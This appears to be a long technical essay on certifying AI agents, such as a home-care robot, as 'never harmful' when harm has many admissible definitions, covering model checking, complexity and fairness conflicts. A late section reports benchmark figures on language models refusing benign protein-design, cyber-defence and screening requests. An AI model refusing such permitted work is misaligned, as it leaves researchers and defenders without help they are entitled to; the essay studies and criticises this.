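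These methods are designed for a robot that has to act even when the candidate formulas conflict and no behaviour can satisfy them all. A certifier can instead withhold the certificate. The weights are also harder to interpret for harm. The teacher presumably had some rule in mind, so each candidate can be given a probability of being that rule. But if severity 5 is a borderline harm, there may be no true threshold to which a probability of 0.7 could refer. The weights could instead measure how many people hold each definition, but then a small minority would again count for very little.

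Weights also don't solve the problem of combining results. If the three definitions of harm in the camera and lock example have equal weight and a certificate requires a total of 0.6, each part passes with two thirds but the whole agent fails with one third. Engineers can avoid this by publishing the weight for each result instead of a pass or fail. If two features are each harmless under definitions with a total weight of 0.95, both are harmless under definitions with a total weight of at least 0.9. With ten such features, the guaranteed weight falls to 0.5. These weights are coherent and informative, but they don't certify that the agent is never harmful.

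The chance-constrained method suggests a better use of weights. Engineers could use them once, to exclude definitions that are too improbable, and then require agreement among the rest. Because this rule is oligarchic, the whole would still be certified if each of its parts were.

### "Tall and not tall"

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary speakers' judgments fit supervaluationism. A contradiction such as "he is tall and not tall" is false on every sharp definition, so on this view it is false even of a borderline case.

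Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in what looked like a police line-up. The men's heights ranged from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". These are the results for the man of 5′11″, the middle height:

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
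| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% |

The first two rows favour supervaluationism. Far more students denied that he was tall than agreed that he was not tall, as one would expect if some thought neither statement was true. The third row counts against it because more students accepted the contradiction than rejected it. Of those who accepted it, 32.4% had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false.

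Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found a similar pattern with shapes. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs, each with a circle and a square, in which the circle moved gradually closer to the square. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square", for all seven pairs on a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). About half the students (76) agreed most in the middle of the series and less towards both ends. Most students' highest rating was a 6 or a 7, and only 14 gave every pair a 1.

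One explanation is that the students changed what they meant by "near" halfway through the sentence. Ripley tested this by comparing sentences that contain "near the square" twice with sentences that contain it once, and found no significant difference in agreement. He thinks this rules out explanations that treat "near" like "you", which can pick out two people only if it occurs twice. He finds two other explanations more plausible, that the standard for nearness shifts while people evaluate the sentence or that borderline contradictions are true.

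These results don't support a switch to subvaluationism. No sharp definition makes anyone both tall and not tall, so the contradiction isn't true under even one of them. Alxatib and Pelletier explain the responses by giving "tall" two readings, tall under every sharp definition and tall under at least one. On their account, listeners normally choose the stronger reading. But nobody could count as tall under every sharp definition and also count as not tall under every one, so listeners interpret the contradiction using the weaker reading, on which it means that the man is a borderline case.

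### A standard for certificates

An engineer can require agreement under every definition without claiming that truth in ordinary language works this way. In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider (2007) argue that a vague sentence has no unique meaning and so is never strictly true, not even "A man with no hairs on his head is bald". But they call a sentence approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of making it exact, and they think this is usually good enough for asserting it. They also quote the philosopher David Lewis's remark that super-truth (truth on every such way) "replaces truth simpliciter as the goal of a cooperative speaker".

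Engineers who certify an agent as "never harmful" don't know exactly what each client understands by "harmful". If the agent passes under every admissible definition, the certificate is accurate on any reasonable reading. If it passes only under most of them, some clients will reasonably read "never harmful" in a way that makes the claim false. This argument for requiring every definition doesn't depend on how students describe a man of 5′11″, so the experiments don't refute it.

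People's judgments about borderline cases matter when engineers collect labels to build the admissible set. In the line-up experiment, 21% of students marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as false. People asked about a late lunch might similarly deny that it is harmful without calling it harmless. If the engineers asked only whether it is harmful, they could mistake a borderline case for a clear one and exclude reasonable definitions on which the late lunch is a harm. They should also ask whether it is not harmful, and treat an outcome as clearly harmless only if people deny that it is harmful and agree that it is not harmful.

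Braun and Sider also identify approximately true claims that speakers shouldn't assert. On every sharp definition of "heap", there is some number *n* such that *n* stones aren't a heap and *n* + 1 stones are. Yet saying so sounds wrong, because it draws attention to vagueness that people usually ignore and leads them to ask for the number. "Some run is harmful" has the same defect for the agent that fetches medicine and prolongs bed rest, since neither run is harmful on both accounts. The engineers should therefore say which run is harmful on which account, because a client who reads only "refuted" will ask which one.

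## How much does it cost to check every definition?

For the requirement "never harmful", checking every definition takes about as much computation as checking one. Engineers mark each state that at least one admissible definition counts as harmful, then run an ordinary model checker once. The agent passes under every definition unless it can reach a marked state, in which case it fails under any definition that counts that state as harmful. This works for any set of admissible definitions, including one whose definitions can't be ordered.

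When the definitions are nested, so that each counts as harmful everything the more lenient ones do, the strictest definition covers all the marked states. For the home-care agent, the strictest threshold is *t* = 3. A second check at the most lenient threshold, *t* = 7, distinguishes "refuted" from "indeterminate". Two checks are therefore enough to determine the verdict, however many thresholds lie between them.

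The second check has no equivalent when the definitions aren't nested. A search for outcomes that every definition counts as harmful would find none for the agent that fetches medicine and prolongs bed rest, although that agent is refuted. The engineers can still avoid repeating the slow part by listing the reachable states once and then going through the list with each definition. With 70 definitions and a model the size of the Care-O-bot's (130,593 states), that takes about 9 million look-ups, which is little work for a laptop.

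### When the strictest definition is not the hardest to pass

Suppose the agent must alert the client's daughter whenever something harmful happens. A stricter definition requires more alerts, so an agent that passes at *t* = 3 passes at every other threshold too. If instead the agent may alert her only about harmful things, a stricter definition permits more alerts, so the hardest threshold to pass is *t* = 7. An agent that alerts her about an outcome of severity 5 passes at 3, 4 and 5 but fails at 6 and 7, so an engineer who checked only the strictest definition, *t* = 3, would verify it by mistake.

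To find which end of the scale to check, the engineer rewrites each requirement so that "not" applies only to basic facts. The first requirement becomes "always (not harmful, or eventually alerted)" and the other becomes "always (not alerted, or harmful)". The strictest definition is the hardest to pass if "harmful" appears only with "not" in front of it, and the most lenient is the hardest if "harmful" appears only without "not".

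*Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking* (Godefroid and Huth, 2005) uses the same feature of a formula to show when strong Kleene evaluation, the faster three-valued method, is exact. If no basic fact appears both with and without "not", the method always agrees with the thorough semantics, which considers every way of filling in the unknowns. Many common requirements meet this condition, such as "*p* never happens" and "whenever *p* happens, *q* eventually follows". When the definitions are nested, the result also applies to harm, because the pessimistic and optimistic copies of the model then match the two ends of the scale.

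If a requirement uses "harmful" both positively and negatively, the hardest threshold to satisfy can lie in the middle. Suppose the agent's log puts severities 4 and 5 in a single category, "moderate incident", and the family wants each category to contain only harms or only outcomes that aren't harms. Severities 4 and 5 must then get the same label, so a threshold that separates them violates the requirement.

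| | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 4 | harmful | harmful | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful |
| Severity 5 | harmful | harmful | harmful | not harmful | not harmful |
| Same label? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The requirement holds at both ends of the scale but fails at *t* = 5, so an engineer who checked only the ends would report "verified" when the correct verdict is "indeterminate". Checking only the ends can also miss a violation of the requirement never to make a situation harmful when it wasn't already. An agent that lets the client's discomfort rise from 4 to 5 violates this requirement only at *t* = 5.

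Strong Kleene evaluation avoids this mistake and correctly gives "unknown" for the log. Godefroid and Huth point out that their condition on "not" is sufficient but not necessary, and that strong Kleene evaluation is also exact for some formulas that break it, such as "*p* if and only if *q*".

### When pooling the definitions raises a false alarm

Marking every state that any definition counts as harmful pools the definitions into one. The pooled definition gives the right answer for "never harmful", but it can be too strict for other requirements. Suppose the agent may harm its client at most once, and on one run it both fetches her medicine and keeps her in bed too long. If we use the temporal account, only one of these acts is a harm, and if we use the counterfactual account, only the other is, so the agent meets the requirement either way. Under the pooled definition both acts are harms,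 so the agent fails.

The same thing happens with limits on risk. Suppose the chance of harm must be at most 1%. The agent has a 0.8% chance of a run that is harmful only on the temporal account and a separate 0.8% chance of a run that is harmful only on the counterfactual account. All its other runs are harmless on both. The chance of harm is 0.8% on each account, so the agent is verified. On the pooled definition it is 1.6%, which is over the limit. With ten such accounts, the pooled figure could be ten times the figure for any one of them.

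A pooled check is conservative, since no single definition can count more runs as harmful than the pooled one. Engineers can try it first and check the definitions individually only if the agent fails. Some clients may want the stricter pooled limit because they care about the 1.6% chance of a run that somebody could reasonably call harmful. Engineers should record that as a separate requirement instead of imposing it by accident.

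### One check per definition

When no shortcut applies, the simplest method is to run the model checker once for each definition. Checking the fridge-door property on the Care-O-bot model took about eleven seconds. At that rate, five thresholds take under a minute, and the 70 definitions on the grid of severities and durations take about 13 minutes. The checks are independent, so several computers can share them.

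The number of definitions grows quickly, though. With ten levels of severity and ten of duration, monotonicity allows C(20,10) = 184,756 definitions, and checking them all would take one computer over three weeks. Adding a third respect with four levels, such as reversibility, to the original four-by-four grid raises the number from 70 to 232,848.

Many of these definitions may agree on everything the agent can do. If the worst outcome an agent can reach has severity 5, thresholds 6 and 7 give its model the same labels, so one check covers both. A few checks can also cover an infinite set of definitions. If the threshold can be any real number from 3 to 7 but severity in the model is always a whole number, every threshold above 4 and up to 5 gives the same labels, and five checks still suffice.

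### Checking many definitions together

Alternatively, the engineers can treat the definition as a fixed unknown inside a single check, as with the variable *t* in the enlarged model. This saves little work for a checker that lists states one by one, because five thresholds can turn 130,593 states into 652,965.

A solver that works with formulas doesn't have to list the definitions. On the ten-by-ten grid, it needs one true-or-false variable for each of the 100 outcomes, plus 180 rules, each requiring that if an outcome is harmful, so is the outcome one step worse in severity or duration. Together, these variables and rules describe all 184,756 definitions. The search may still be slow in the worst case, but a solver can often discard thousands of definitions at once, for example when they differ only on outcomes irrelevant to the requirement.

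The engineers can also compute the exact set of thresholds under which a requirement holds. For "never harmful" they need only the worst reachable severity, since the agent passes at every threshold above it. For any other requirement that only gets easier or only gets harder as the threshold rises, they can repeatedly halve the range, which locates the boundary among 1,000 thresholds in about ten checks. When the set may have gaps, they query the solver for a threshold that fails, exclude it and repeat until it finds no more. For the log with the "moderate incident" category, the solver first returns *t* = 5 and then finds no other failure, so the requirement holds at 3, 4, 6 and 7. This takes two queries instead of five checks, and the family learns which reading of "harmful" makes the requirement fail.

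In *Partial Models*, Famelis, Salay and Chechik measured how much time engineers can save by checking many software designs together. In one example, a team has six possible designs for a file-sharing program because it hasn't decided whether the program should keep uploading after a download finishes, or whether users may restart a finished download. A single diagram marks the parts that vary as "maybe", and a formula specifies which combinations the team allows. Two solver queries then show whether a property holds for all, some or none of the designs.

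Famelis and colleagues generated random models with 5, 50, 100 or 200 alternatives and compared the joint check with checking each alternative separately. The joint check was about 2.5 times as fast with 5 alternatives, and between 20 and 30 times as fast with 50 or more. They also tried it on a real bug in the diagram editor UMLet, where pasted items could end up hidden behind others. Their proposed fix could be completed in 220 ways. The joint check showed that all of them still created a new item on pasting, but only some put it on top. It was about 31 times as fast on both questions.

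Building a new diagram of all the alternatives that pass, or all that fail, often took longer than the conventional method. In the UMLet case, it took about 5 times as long for one property and 20 times for the other. An engineer who only wants a verdict on harm would therefore gain more than one who wants a compact description of every definition the agent fails.

The speed-ups may not carry over fully to harm, because most of the test inputs were random and the properties concerned a design's structure, such as whether two transitions connect the same pair of states, rather than its behaviour over whole runs. Famelis and colleagues consider featured transition systems the work most closely related to their method. A featured transition system describes the behaviour of a family of related products in one model by marking each transition with the features it depends on. Engineers could similarly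 mark each "harmful" label with the definitions that assign it.

### Checking a random sample

If the admissible set is too large to check in full, the engineers could draw definitions at random. Suppose they draw 688 independently and the agent passes under all of them. If more than 1% of the definitions would fail it, the chance of this happening would be below 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.1%. They can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the definitions fail the agent. The general formula for the number of draws is

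*n* ≥ ln(*δ*) / ln(1 − *ε*)

where *ε* is the share of failing definitions they are willing to miss and *δ* is the risk of being wrong. The number doesn't depend on the size of the admissible set.

But a failure rate of at most 1% could still mean that the agent fails more than 1,800 of the 184,756 definitions, and failing even one makes it indeterminate. If only one definition failed, the engineers would need nearly 1.3 million draws to be 99.9% confident of catching it, about seven times as many checks as checking every definition once.

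The 1% also depends on how the engineers draw the definitions. They might give every definition the same chance, or choose a stakeholder first and then one of that person's definitions. If a definition that reflects the interests of people with advanced dementia has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked on each draw, 688 draws will miss it about 93% of the time. Sampling therefore makes the engineers weight the definitions, which the requirement to check every definition was meant to avoid.

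Sampling works much better for showing that an agent is *not* verified, because one failing definition is enough, whatever distribution it was sampled from. It makes sense to sample first and start the exhaustive check only if no sampled definition fails.

### What the complexity results are about

The literature on three-valued model checking contains some alarming worst-case results, stated in terms of three complexity classes. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. EXPSPACE allows the memory to grow exponentially. 2EXPTIME allows the running time to grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds 4 billion for *n* = 5. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

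| Problem | Question | Cost in the length of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| LTL model checking | Do all runs of the system satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL generalized model checking | Does some completion of a partial model satisfy the formula on all its runs? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, under a weaker ordering of models | Can each run be completed so that it satisfies the formula? | EXPSPACE-complete |
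| Standpoint LTL satisfiability | Could any model at all satisfy the formula? | EXPSPACE-complete |

Godefroid and Piterman proved the results for generalized model checking, correcting an earlier claim by Bruns and Godefroid that single exponential time was enough. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the model for safety requirements such as "never harmful", and quadratically for response requirements such as "whenever something harmful happens, eventually alert the daughter".

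Also, only one of the two checks that determine a verdict has this high complexity. Checking whether *all* completions satisfy the formula needs only PSPACE, because an ordinary model checker can guess the unknown labels as it goes. Checking whether *some* completion satisfies it is harder, but for harm this only separates "refuted" from "indeterminate", so a company that only wants to know whether its agent is verified can skip it.

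The weaker ordering takes less computation because each run can use its own completion. This is the wrong check for harm, because all the runs have to be harmless under a single definition.

*Computational Complexity of Standpoint LTL* corrects the claim by Gigante and colleagues that satisfiability in standpoint LTL can be decided in PSPACE, and identifies a restricted version of the logic for which it can. Satisfiability matters when several stakeholders submit requirements and the engineers want to know whether any agent could meet them all. The result doesn't establish how much computation is needed to check an agent they already have.

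Unknown facts can make a simple problem hard. Godefroid notes in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* that generalized model checking becomes satisfiability when every fact in the model is unknown. In propositional logic, which has no notion of time, evaluating a formula takes linear time, but deciding whether some completion makes it true is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input.

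### Why fixed definitions avoid the worst case

Godefroid and Piterman prove the 2EXPTIME bound by showing that generalized model checking is at least as hard as realizability, the problem of deciding whether a program can respond to every possible sequence of inputs so that a given formula always holds. In their translation, the unknown labels correspond to the program's outputs and a completion corresponds to the program itself. Each label in a completion can depend on everything that has happened so far.

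A definition of harm doesn't have this freedom, because it gives each state one fixed label. If the model has finitely many states, the engineers can therefore run one ordinary model check per definition. With *n* borderline outcomes, there are at most 2ⁿ definitions. A computer can check them one at a time, reusing the same memory, so both questions stay within PSPACE as long as checking whether a labelling is admissible does too. The running time can still grow exponentially with *n*, but not doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

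The argument depends on the model recording everything the definitions need. If one definition treats a year of lukewarm suppers as a harm, the model has to count them, which could multiply the number of states by several hundred. Counterfactual definitions need the outcome of the default action as well as that of the action taken. These additions may add more computation than the number of definitions does.

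### When even one definition is too many

So far, a single check has needed only modest computing resources, because the Care-O-bot follows 31 hand-written behaviours. If a neural network chooses the agent's actions, engineers may be unable to complete the check for even one sharp definition.

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers gives an idea of what current tools can do. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every small change to one picture. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered, and still call neural network verification "an open problem". Each set of tasks may take at most six hours, for example 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero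 for a timeout.

Supervaluationist verification would fit the competition's file format reasonably well. A specification in this format describes a counterexample and may contain "or", so engineers could write "harmful on definition 1 or harmful on definition 2" as a single task. The 2026 version also allows several networks in one specification, which would help if the definitions of harm were trained classifiers, as they could be in a version space.

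Computer arithmetic can blur a sharp threshold. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer overrules another tool's proof. They concede that the result in such cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. For the same reason, an agent whose worst outcome scores 4.99997 on a learned severity scale could pass or fail at *t* = 5.

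The size of network that verification tools can handle varies enormously. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers that examine a network's actual program code, and puts their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. *Vancomycert* (2026), a paper on a certified drug-delivery system, states that the verifier Marabou can handle up to 68 million nodes, but adds that solvers still limit what engineers can feasibly verify. The property being checked also matters, since a large network with a simple property may be easier to verify than a small one with a complicated property.

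*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the stronger claim that for some networks, any verifier that always reaches a definite answer needs exponential time. Taken literally, this would resolve P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, so the claim presumably rests on an unproved assumption. Most computer scientists would accept that assumption, and the claim is a sound guide in practice. Verifiers that scale to large networks replace the network with a simpler approximation, and they sometimes fail to prove things that are true. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one competing tool used a statistical method instead, which handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

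A network can pass every test and still fail on inputs that weren't tested. *Spec2Weights* (2026) had language models write small networks to a specification and then certified them. One network for finding shortest paths passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but the certificate showed that it fails once the distance reaches 4,097. These certificates were easy to compute because the networks had an unusually simple structure. For example, one that computes the checksum of a card number can reach only 145 states. None of the certified networks was a transformer, the type used in today's language models.

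Only very narrow properties of transformers have been verified so far. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), the only behaviour verified at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is closing quotation marks. That result applies to a specially constructed version of the model and a limited set of prompts, and a counterexample exists outside that set. A proof that a system is never harmful would have to cover anything a client might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try a share of all possible inputs that doesn't shrink as the inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

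AI may reduce the work of producing proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) judges that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. They can propose a long proof, and a small trusted program rejects it if any step is wrong. This helps most with conventional software. The specification remains the weak point, because a proof checker can't detect a mistaken definition of harm.

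### Checking actions instead of the network

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI propose that a large network suggest an action and a separate verifier check it against a model of the world before the agent carries it out. They then don't need to prove anything about the inside of the network. If the check fails, or if events stop matching the model, a simpler, already verified controller takes over. The guarantee may cover only a short period, after which the system must pass the check again or shut down.

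Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that any such proof concerns a simplified model rather than the world, needs detailed data about the current situation, and will hold only briefly. Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being exact. For example, it can leave the temperature of a hot ring open as long as it includes a correct upper limit. This seems right for kitchens and machinery, where engineers already work with such limits. It is less convincing for a conversation that leaves the client distressed, because nobody has a comparable limit on how people react to what they hear.

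Checking each action also leaves less time for extra definitions. Certifying a fixed design can take weeks, but an agent about to catch a falling client has perhaps a second. If one check takes 0.2 seconds, a single processor can check five thresholds in that time but not 70 unrelated definitions. It would have time to check the pooled definition, but this would produce some false alarms.

A cautious model adds false alarms because it includes runs that can't happen in reality as well as all those that can. If the agent is "never harmful" on every run in the model, it is never harmful on the real ones, so a "verified" verdict also holds in reality under every definition. A "refuted" or "indeterminate" verdict may not, because the run on which the agent reaches severity 5 may exist only in the model. The engineers would have to rule that out before they could attribute the verdict to the vagueness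 of "harmful".

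## How many useful systems does the requirement rule out?

Suppose the home-care agent can take 100 actions. For 60 of them the worst possible outcome has severity 2 or less, for 30 it has severity 3 to 6, and for 10 it has severity 7 or more. To get a certificate, the engineers have to disable every action that at least one admissible threshold counts as harmful. They therefore disable 40 actions, although only 10 are clearly harmful.

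A single threshold would rule out fewer actions. Suppose that, of the 30 borderline actions, 12 have a worst severity of 3, nine have 4, six have 5 and three have 6. An engineer who chose *t* = 5 would disable 19 actions and keep 81. The agent loses the other 21 borderline actions because the engineers must also satisfy people who draw the line at 3 or 4.

### What the loss depends on

The number of definitions doesn't by itself determine how many actions the requirement rules out. Adding thresholds at 5.5 and 6.5 rules out no further actions, because *t* = 3 already rules out everything they do. When definitions can't be ordered by strictness, the total depends on how much they overlap. Ten definitions that each rule out three actions could together rule out as few as 3 actions or as many as 30.

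How often the agent meets borderline cases matters more. A client who needs the 30 borderline actions once a year will hardly notice their loss, but if one of them is helping her out of bed, which could bruise her arm, she will notice every morning. Engineers can reduce the loss by disabling an action only in the states where it could go wrong. For example, carrying soup may be harmless while the client is sitting at the table but a borderline risk while she is standing in the doorway, so the agent can wait until she sits down.

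Systems with many possible actions are unlikely to pass without changes like these. If 1% of actions have a worst outcome that some definition counts as harmful, and we pick an agent's actions independently, an agent with 100 actions has a 37% chance of having no such action (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 actions, the chance is below 1%.

### Requirements that no system can meet

Sometimes disabling actions doesn't help, because every option counts as harm under one of the definitions. Suppose a patient's welfare is 5, and it will fall to 4 if the agent treats her and to 2 if it doesn't. On the temporal account, which compares her welfare with what it was before, she suffers harm either way. If the agent is responsible for both outcomes, it fails whatever it does. If it is responsible only for what it actively does, the result is worse, because treating her counts as harming her and leaving her alone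 doesn't, so the only agent that passes is one that lets her welfare fall to 2.

In other cases the agent can satisfy each definition separately but not all of them together. Suppose a client with dementia tends to leave the house at night. One admissible definition counts injuries that the agent fails to prevent as harm, but not confinement. Another counts confinement and injuries that the agent causes, but not injuries it fails to prevent. The agent can satisfy the first definition by locking the door and the second by leaving it open. If those are its only options, it can't satisfy both.

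Fairness has a well-known conflict of this kind. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both sides can be right about the numbers, because four quantities are tied together:

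FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the precision, the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to label high-risk, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk. By the formula, if two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ.

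Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and get the label | 400 | 160 |
| Get the label | 500 | 200 |
| Get the label but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% at the same precision, the tool would have to label only 125 of the group's members, 100 of them correctly. It would then miss 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%. Under the formula, the one exception is a tool that never labels anyone by mistake, since its false-positive rate is zero in every group.

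The real gap in base rates was smaller. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even so, equal precision and equal miss rates would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores instead of labels. They consider three conditions:

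- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% should turn out to reoffend.
- People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This holds however one computes the scores, so it applies to human judges as well.

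If the admissible set for "fair" contains both equal precision and equal error rates, no tool can be verified as fair outside these special cases. A tool that meets only the first criterion and a tool that meets only the second are both indeterminate, so the verdict doesn't help a court choose between them. Both criteria can still be reasonable even though they conflict, since each can be met alone and a defendant could fairly complain about a tool that failed either one.

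Engineers should look for such conflicts before redesigning a system. For each situation the system can get into, they can use a solver to check whether any available option passes under every definition. If none does, improving how the system chooses between options won't help. The engineers need either to add a new option or to keep the system out of that situation.

### How often language models refuse harmless requests

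Refusals by language models give some indirect evidence of how much caution reduces a system's usefulness in practice. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters, and both measures also block some harmless requests.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three, with the same task but different target proteins in each set. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human growth-factor receptor ("benign"), to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium ("borderline") or to a bacterial toxin ("dual-use"). Each model received each prompt five times. Across 18 of the models, the refusal rates were 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

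Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for something dangerous, to test whether a model refuses when it should. The five models in this table refused all 15 every time.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
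| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |

Models that are equally strict about openly dangerous requests therefore differ widely in what else they refuse. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at the maximum. Some of this caution added no safety on this test.

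Other 2026 measurements also showed that caution can stop legitimate work. Campbell (2026), *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes requests from students who were defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the paper behind that article, explains that attackers and defenders use the same terms. Of 2,390 legitimate requests, 12.2% were refused. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a system, and zero for log analysis. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested screening sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

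Anthropic's own figures are much lower. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests. A LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, gives the company's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 as 0.23%, but that model refused 32.9% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. Beam, an open-weight model, complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests, according to its developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Rates like these depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. People who seldom ask about anything near the border of harm will lose little to a cautious model, but protein designers will lose more because they work near it all day.

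### Why refusals don't measure the method

None of these models checks a request against a set of definitions. A refusal shows that training or a filter put the request on the wrong side of one boundary, but we can't infer from it whether reasonable definitions of harm disagree about the request. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a case in which a journalist at Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and a filter passed the question to a less capable model. No reasonable definition of harm would count answering that question as harmful, and Fable 5 soon answered it normally.

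Refusals can also depend on details that have no bearing on harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a gamble and a sure thing. In one task, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure thing came first. Parity, the rule that relevantly identical cases get the same label, excludes any definition of harm whose labels change with the order of the options.

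So refusal rates may overstate how many useful systems the method would rule out, since a checker with an explicit admissible set would not reject something merely because of a word or the order of two options. But they may also understate it, because a filter classifies a request by what usually follows from it, while "never harmful" covers everything that could follow. An explanation of how a lock works is harmless in nearly every conversation, but a cautious model of the world will include at least one run in which a burglar reads it.

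A refusal isn't automatically safe either. If a hospital's network is under attack and a language model refuses to help close the security gap, that refusal will be a harm under some definitions. Verifiers would have to check refusals too, and might find that neither helping nor refusing passes under every definition.

To measure directly how much usefulness the requirement removes, engineers would need an agent with a known list of actions, a set of admissible definitions fixed in advance, and a record of how often clients need each action. They could then report both the number of actions the agent loses and the share of useful tasks it can no longer do.

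### Relaxing the requirement

If the requirement for a certificate is too demanding, or no system can meet it, the engineers can weaken it in several ways. Suppose that, for the client with dementia, they add a third option, an alarm that wakes a carer when she opens the door. She might slip before the carer arrives, and the carer might lead her back to bed against her will. Suppose also that we can score how badly each option falls short of each definition, where 0 means that it meets the definition.

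| Option | Shortfall if preventable injury counts | Shortfall if confinement counts | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it open | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Use the alarm | 2 | 1 | 2 |

**Removing a definition.** If the engineers drop the definition that counts confinement, they can verify an agent that locks the door. The certificate is then false under the definition held by anyone who thinks that locking a person in harms her, and it doesn't protect people from being locked in. Dropping a definition can also let through too much. Without the temporal account, the agent that treats the patient passes on the counterfactual account, with "do nothing" as the default, but so does the agent that leaves her to get worse, because on that account doing nothing can't harm her. When the definitions lie on a single scale, only dropping the strictest one recovers any actions.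 Dropping *t* = 3 gives the home-care agent back 12 of its 100 actions, and dropping *t* = 7 gives back none. Engineers will therefore always be under pressure to drop the definitions that protect people most, whether or not those are the least reasonable.

**Ranking the definitions.** The engineers could instead tell the agent to meet the most important definition first and to consider the others only when more than one option meets it. If preventable injury comes first, the agent locks the door, since only that option has a shortfall of 0 on injury. The engineers keep the full guarantee for the top definition, but for the other they can promise only that the agent will not confine the client unless preventing injury requires it. The agent also accepts 5 points of confinement to avoid 2 points of injury, and would accept 10, because a strict ranking ignores amounts.

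The rule of minimising the worst shortfall picks the alarm, which seems the most humane of the three options. It also correctly chooses to treat the patient, since on the temporal account treatment falls short by 1 and neglect by 3, and on the counterfactual account neither falls short. But under this rule we can no longer claim that the agent is never harmful, because the alarm fails both definitions. An agent that uses the alarm is therefore refuted, while agents that lock the door or leave it open are only indeterminate. A certificate could guarantee at most that the agent misses no definition by more than 2 points.

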